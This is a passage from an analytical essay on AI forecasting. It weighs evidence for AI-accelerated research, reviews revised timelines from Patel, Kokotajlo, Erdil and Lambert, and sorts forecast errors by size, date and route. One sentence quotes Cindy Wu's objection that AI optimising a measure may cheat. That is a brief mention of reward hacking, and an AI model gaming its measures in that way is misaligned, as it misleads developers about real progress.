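If the amount of computation stays the same, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes about six times (2.5²) as much effective labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests a speed-up of around tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold. Both figures are very uncertain, and Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence.

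Greenblatt, who had lengthened his timelines in August 2025, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Even two organisations with access to the same private data could disagree about when the change happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

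OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling about seven times faster in February 2026, but this is uncertain as separate confirmation because Cotra and Denain had data on only 13 models and the change may have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI, after struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, applied two years of research at once and used computing power it had been unable to exploit.

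This explanation is arithmetically possible. At 0.022 a year, the loss fell by about 0.07 in the three years or so before February. If nearly all of that drop came before the two difficult years, the underlying rate was closer to 0.06 a year. At that rate, two years of delayed progress plus nine months of new progress would lower the loss by about 0.16, more than the drop of roughly 0.12 on METR's later trend line. The explanation would fail if the loss had fallen steadily through the two difficult years.

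Two combined measures of what models can do did not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

### Patel's new date and his old complaint

In June 2025 Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI's failure to learn on the job was a reason to expect slow progress. In his November 2026 essay, he forecast that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. Earlier in 2026 he would have said this was most of a decade away. METR's report and the results in mathematics contributed to the change. He also cited Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

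Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at. A computer can quickly check whether a change lowers a model's loss, so AI can try enormous numbers of ideas. He replies to Ord that AI companies mainly want results and can do without a beautiful theory. Improvements also spread to other tasks. For example, researchers designed the transformer for translation, and it proved useful for almost everything else. Patel therefore thinks automated research could make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

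In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still says that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. He says GPT-6 "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He previously doubted that AI could solve the learning problem for itself, but he now expects narrow progress in AI research to come first and remove the other limitations.

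A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that the hard part is finding a measure that AI can optimise without cheating. Patel suggests testing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. That is a reasonable test of fast learning, but it does not cover the kind of learning he cares most about. Testing whether a model becomes a good editor after six months with one podcast takes six months. A company could run many trials at once, but it would still have to wait for the results before trying the next idea.

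Other forecasters looked at much the same evidence and disagreed. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, agree on much but differ over whether AI could keep improving itself rapidly with a fixed supply of computing power. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), Nathan Lambert thinks colleagues are impressed by engineering gains that will make experiments easier but won't make models fundamentally different.

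| Forecaster | Forecast | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation of work | Median 2040 |
| Lambert | AI automates pretraining research for today's kinds of model | Two to three years |

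Kokotajlo expects inefficient learning from data to disappear quickly once AI has automated AI research. Lambert could be right about pretraining research without that happening. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that people often compare dates for different events, such as the automation of research and the automation of all office work. But Kokotajlo and Erdil give odds for the same event. Erdil gave an 80% chance that it would not happen by the start of 2029, and Kokotajlo a little under 50%. If it has not happened by then, that will favour Erdil by only about 1.6 to 1. If it has, that will favour Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 to 1.

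### Errors of size, date and route

A forecast can be wrong about how large a change will be, when it will happen or what will cause it. Todd's forecast of 32% for FrontierMath was wrong about the size of the change. McLau correctly expected an OpenAI model to solve a Millennium Prize problem, and his main error was the date.

Errors about how AI would progress are harder to notice. In August 2025 Greenblatt thought that if AI fully automated AI research before 2028, this would probably involve a breakthrough that broke the existing trend. The acceleration METR describes seems to have come largely from researchers using better versions of the coding agents they already had, and it needed no single new method that anyone has made public. Patel made a similar error by his own account, if his new view is correct, by treating learning on the job as a requirement for the most important advances.

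Errors about the date and errors about the route need different corrections. A forecaster who is nine months off can usually keep the same theory and move the date. If the route is wrong, it is a mistake to wait for the expected sign, because the effect may arrive without it. One input to the biological anchors model was wrong, so replacing it repaired much of the forecast. A forecaster who had assumed that no AI could do original mathematics without continual learning would have needed a different theory.

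### Whether to discount every claim of an imminent jump

The eight failed claims about 2025 are evidence against giving high probabilities to claims that a jump is near, but they don't justify ignoring such claims. If each had a 30% chance of coming true, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that all eight would fail would be only 0.7⁸, or 6%. With a 10% chance each, it would be 43%, so eight failures are too few to distinguish a 10% chance from no chance at all.

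If 100 people each make a prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, about ten will be right. Writers will overrate forecasters if they remember only those ten, or dismiss them all if they remember only the other 90. Judging Schmidt fairly would require collecting his other predictions as well as the successful one about mathematics.

Some near-term claims came true. Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models would work independently for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026, and METR's estimate passed eight hours in February, at least for tasks that models complete half the time. Anyone who ignored all such claims would not have expected this or the results in mathematics. Todd's rule of allowing up to three times as long as predicted would have worked for McLau, whose problem took about 21 months instead of a year, but not for driverless cars.

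The accuracy of a forecast seems to depend more on its scope than on how soon its deadline is. Forecasts about tasks with checkable answers often came true on time or within a year or so, while forecasts that AI would do every job did much worse. David Patterson said in 2025 that there was "zero chance" of not reaching such AI by the end of 2026, and Emad Mostaque expected AI to do any job on the other side of a screen better than a person by then. With less than a month left, models still cannot replace a podcast's video editor, so they meet neither standard.

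Forecasts often use vague wording that combines the two kinds of claim. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats this forecast sceptically. Anthropic's definition of the term includes intellectual ability equal to that of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and the ability to use every interface available to a person doing digital work. The mathematics results support the first part of the definition for one discipline, but provide much less evidence about the second part.

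Patel's forecast for 2030 combines the same two kinds of prediction. He predicts that AI will soon match the best AI researchers, whose work has many checkable results. Recent forecasts about that kind of work have more often been too slow than too fast. He also predicts that AI will then quickly match experts in every field, which resembles the forecasts that failed and deserves more skepticism.
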